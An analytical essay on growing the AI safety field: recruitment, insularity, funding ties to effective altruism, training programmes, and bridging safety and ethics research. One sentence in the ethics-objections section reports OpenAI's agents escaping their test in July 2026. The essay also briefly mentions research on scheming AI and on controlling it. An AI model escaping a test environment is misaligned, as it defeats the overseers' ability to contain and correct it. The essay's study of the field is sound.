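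The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject, so the result is weak evidence about machine learning researchers. Field's randomised experiment did include them, but its short texts had no clear effect. A longer encounter may do more. To test this, an organiser could invite researchers to a talk, admit a random half of those who accept, and survey both halves six months later. A second talk by a sceptic would show whether the strength of the arguments persuaded the audience or any good speaker would have done so.

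### Why the most worried area may not supply the most recruits

The number of people who might move into AI risk research from a given area depends on how many researchers work there, what share of them are worried, and what share of the worried would change their work. Surveys measure, at most, the share who are worried.

Suppose 20% of 10,000 vision researchers are worried about AI risk, compared with 50% of 1,000 researchers in a smaller area. Vision then has 2,000 worried researchers and the smaller area has 500. If both groups were equally willing to move into AI risk research, vision would supply more recruits, and a recruiter who looked only at percentages would choose the wrong area. But if 10% of the worried researchers in the smaller area would move, because their skills fit the open problems better, and only 1% of those in vision would, the smaller area would supply 50 recruits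 and vision 20.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates later looked for characteristics that predict an interest in alignment. Gates calls the work "a messy process" and gives conclusions without the analysis behind them, so it offers recruiters little guidance. The link Field found between familiarity and concern is no more useful to them, since it may only reflect the safety researchers in the sample.

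### One close group or many research areas?

Someone with money for AI risk research could spend it on people who are already committed, or on getting people across machine learning interested. Granovetter's threshold model suggests one advantage of concentrating the money on committed people, which is that a demanding practice can take hold in a cluster when it would fail in a scattered group. Another advantage is speed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been picking a new team, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that hiring people he already knew was much easier because he didn't have to vet them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

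Criticism of AI risk research is weaker when reviewers overlook the same flaws. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a paper. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they learned the subject from the same people and overlook the same things, all three will miss it up to 30% of the time.

There are signs of this problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Language researchers complained that newcomers trained in the safety community ignored mainstream conferences and "rediscovered" existing methods. Other critics have compared research on scheming AI systems with the study of ape language 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. These critics still think scheming deserves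 study but want stricter evidence for it.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because people outside a group are most likely to notice what its members take for granted.

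Spreading the work across research areas would bring in more critics and more methods, and would probably raise its standing among other scientists. It also has drawbacks. Peer review in machine learning is slow and often careless, and some reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Money and fashion can attract people with little interest in the original problem. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave this as part of the reason mechanistic interpretability is popular among language researchers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

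A larger field is also not necessarily more useful. The essay *What just happened?* argues that no widely shared definition of "alignment research" still picks out work that is reliably good for the world. Someone who accepts this would want to know what new researchers are working on before treating their number as good news.

These advantages and drawbacks differ by task. A small team testing an unreleased model a week before its launch needs speed and trust. Governments may act on a claim that a model is scheming, so hostile readers with no stake in its being true should check it.

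### How the AI safety community grew

The committed group did not form by chance. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping circles merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. These circles were interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Four activities hold the community together:

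- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums on how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Each step introduces her to more people who share the community's assumptions. In 2022 the Future Fund became a large new source of money for this process. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund until his exchange went bankrupt that year.

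They criticise the community for fusing moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and say its members bring both into public debate through their positions in companies, universities and policy organisations. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview, Shazeda Ahmed added that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant, without asking what its donors wanted to promote. She also described forum users advising each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. A philosopher had asked her whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers with tobacco money are expected to, and Ahmed said it tended to do the opposite.

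The complaint about disclosure is hard to rebut, and fixing the problem would take little effort. The broader criticism is less decisive, because a biased community can still be right about a danger. But funding can determine which dangers researchers study at all.

People inside the community accept part of the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, lists insularity and too little independent thought among the movement's mistakes. Transformer makes a similar case, even though its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder linked to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. In partial defence, Transformer argues that the small circle of donors and researchers is unsurprising, because few others would do this work for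 almost a decade and federal agencies still have little interest in funding it. Its sources generally thought people handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes leaving the community intact but requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break it. These requirements would allow outsiders to check claims, but would help only if outsiders took the trouble to do so.

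Ahmed and colleagues' description of the field may also be less accurate now. In the count of papers at three large conferences, most safety papers from 2026 had no known link to an established safety organisation or funder, though the original community may still have most of the influence over policy and grants.

### Training programmes

The best-known route into the field is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and by 2025 the programme was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Effective altruist donors fund both MATS and ARENA, another training programme, so newer entrants pass through programmes with the same few backers.

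The rise in applications shows that many people want to enter AI safety, but the established researchers in Gates's interviews were mostly uninterested. They may have been less interested than people starting their careers because they had research programmes to protect, or attitudes may have changed because of events in the years between the interviews and the applications.

A fairer test of a programme would compare its graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The number of applications doesn't show what a programme achieves, and neither does the share of its graduates who work in AI safety, because a selective programme admits people who would probably have found such work anyway. If 80% of graduates and 60% of the near misses worked in the field two years later, the programme would have added about 20 percentage points. The comparison should also separate graduates by employer,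 since training people for frontier companies does less for outside scrutiny than training them for universities or governments.

People brought in through training and recruitment can also end up training and recruiting others instead of doing research. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* discusses the argument that anyone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If all of those people also become recruiters, nobody is left to do the research.

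### Proposals to connect safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within safety or within ethics, and they propose three ways to connect the two fields. The first is a shared benchmark, which might require a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards) and also treat different groups of people fairly. The second is joint conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. The third is for each field to borrow the other's methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability tools to audit a biased system, and safety researchers could involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

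Compulsory co-authorship would be the easiest of these to fake. A team could add a social scientist's name to a finished paper, and the network would look better connected although nobody had learned anything. The share of ties between the fields is a useful measure, but it would stop being informative if conferences made it a target.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to start from shared problems. They had a language model score how far 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. It put 95.4% in a category they call "disengagement". Only 59 papers did both, and 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject its approach. The label makes the result sound more hostile than it is, because a paper on noisy training images counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss injustice. The scores were also hard to assign.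 The model and the human checkers agreed only moderately at first, and agreement improved after the humans read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

Of the 59 papers that connect the two fields, almost a third concerned moral reasoning, for example whose values an AI system should have, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None concerned robustness to attacks, so Roytburg and Miller's benchmark, which combines jailbreaks with fairness, would cover a nearly unstudied area. That could make it valuable, or it could mean that few people see a real connection.

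Each side objects to working with the other. Many ethics researchers argue that existential risk is a distraction, because money, talent and attention spent on a speculative catastrophe are unavailable for people whom AI is harming now. Whether this is true of money depends on what donors would otherwise have funded, and someone who gives to prevent extinction might never have paid for research on biased hiring software. The argument is stronger for attention, because policy staff have limited time. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said in the 2024 podcast that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. However, "speculative" has been a less accurate description since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test, which was a loss of control though not a catastrophe.

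Engineers object that ethics research offers vague remedies. An engineer can't tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model's training. A fairness score in a benchmark would be specific enough, but it would leave out much of what ethics researchers care about, such as whether anyone should build the system at all.

The two sides may be able to cooperate without agreeing on what safety means. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that groups can share while each understands it in its own way. His example is a US executive order whose idea of safety ranged from civil rights to biological weapons. He also warns that this looseness lets companies and governments use terms such as "catastrophic risk" for their own ends. A precise definition would also cause disputes. If AI safety means any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, research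 on biased hiring software already counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but show that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that merging the two communities would be feasible, or even desirable, because separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry. That is also the best reason not to see every gap in the co-authorship network as a problem.

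### Public dialogue and specialist research

Given how uneven opinion is, O'Donovan and colleagues instead want researchers and the public to discuss a wider range of hopes and fears, and policy makers to work with researchers on risks that already concern people rather than speculate about future ones. Most of their respondents also thought that the technology industry has too much say over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues fear that these discussions will become harder as AI research moves into companies, which have reasons to keep their staff quiet.

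A wider dialogue would be useful whatever one thinks about extinction risk. Gates's interviews went well partly because they gave researchers most of an hour to object. But what most researchers worry about is a weak basis for deciding what researchers should study. How many people should work on a danger depends on how bad and how likely it is, whether research can reduce it, and how many people already work on it. Few doctors name a new pandemic as their greatest daily worry, but a country still needs some doctors to prepare for one.

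Even if research effort should match the popularity of each concern, the present division of work would not be justified. About 3% of answers in the UCL survey named existential risk as the greatest worry, but less than 0.1% of papers in the three-conference count were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems or about controlling systems that may work against their users. Other topics, such as interpretability, also bear on existential risk, so the true share of relevant work is higher, but these two subjects are clearly not crowded.

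AI risk specialists are poor judges of how much their speciality matters, since their jobs depend on the answer and most of them entered the field because they were already worried. Funders could pay researchers from vision, robotics or ethics to review the specialists' claims, and choose some reviewers because they are sceptical. Research areas where few people are worried are as useful for finding reviewers as areas where many are.
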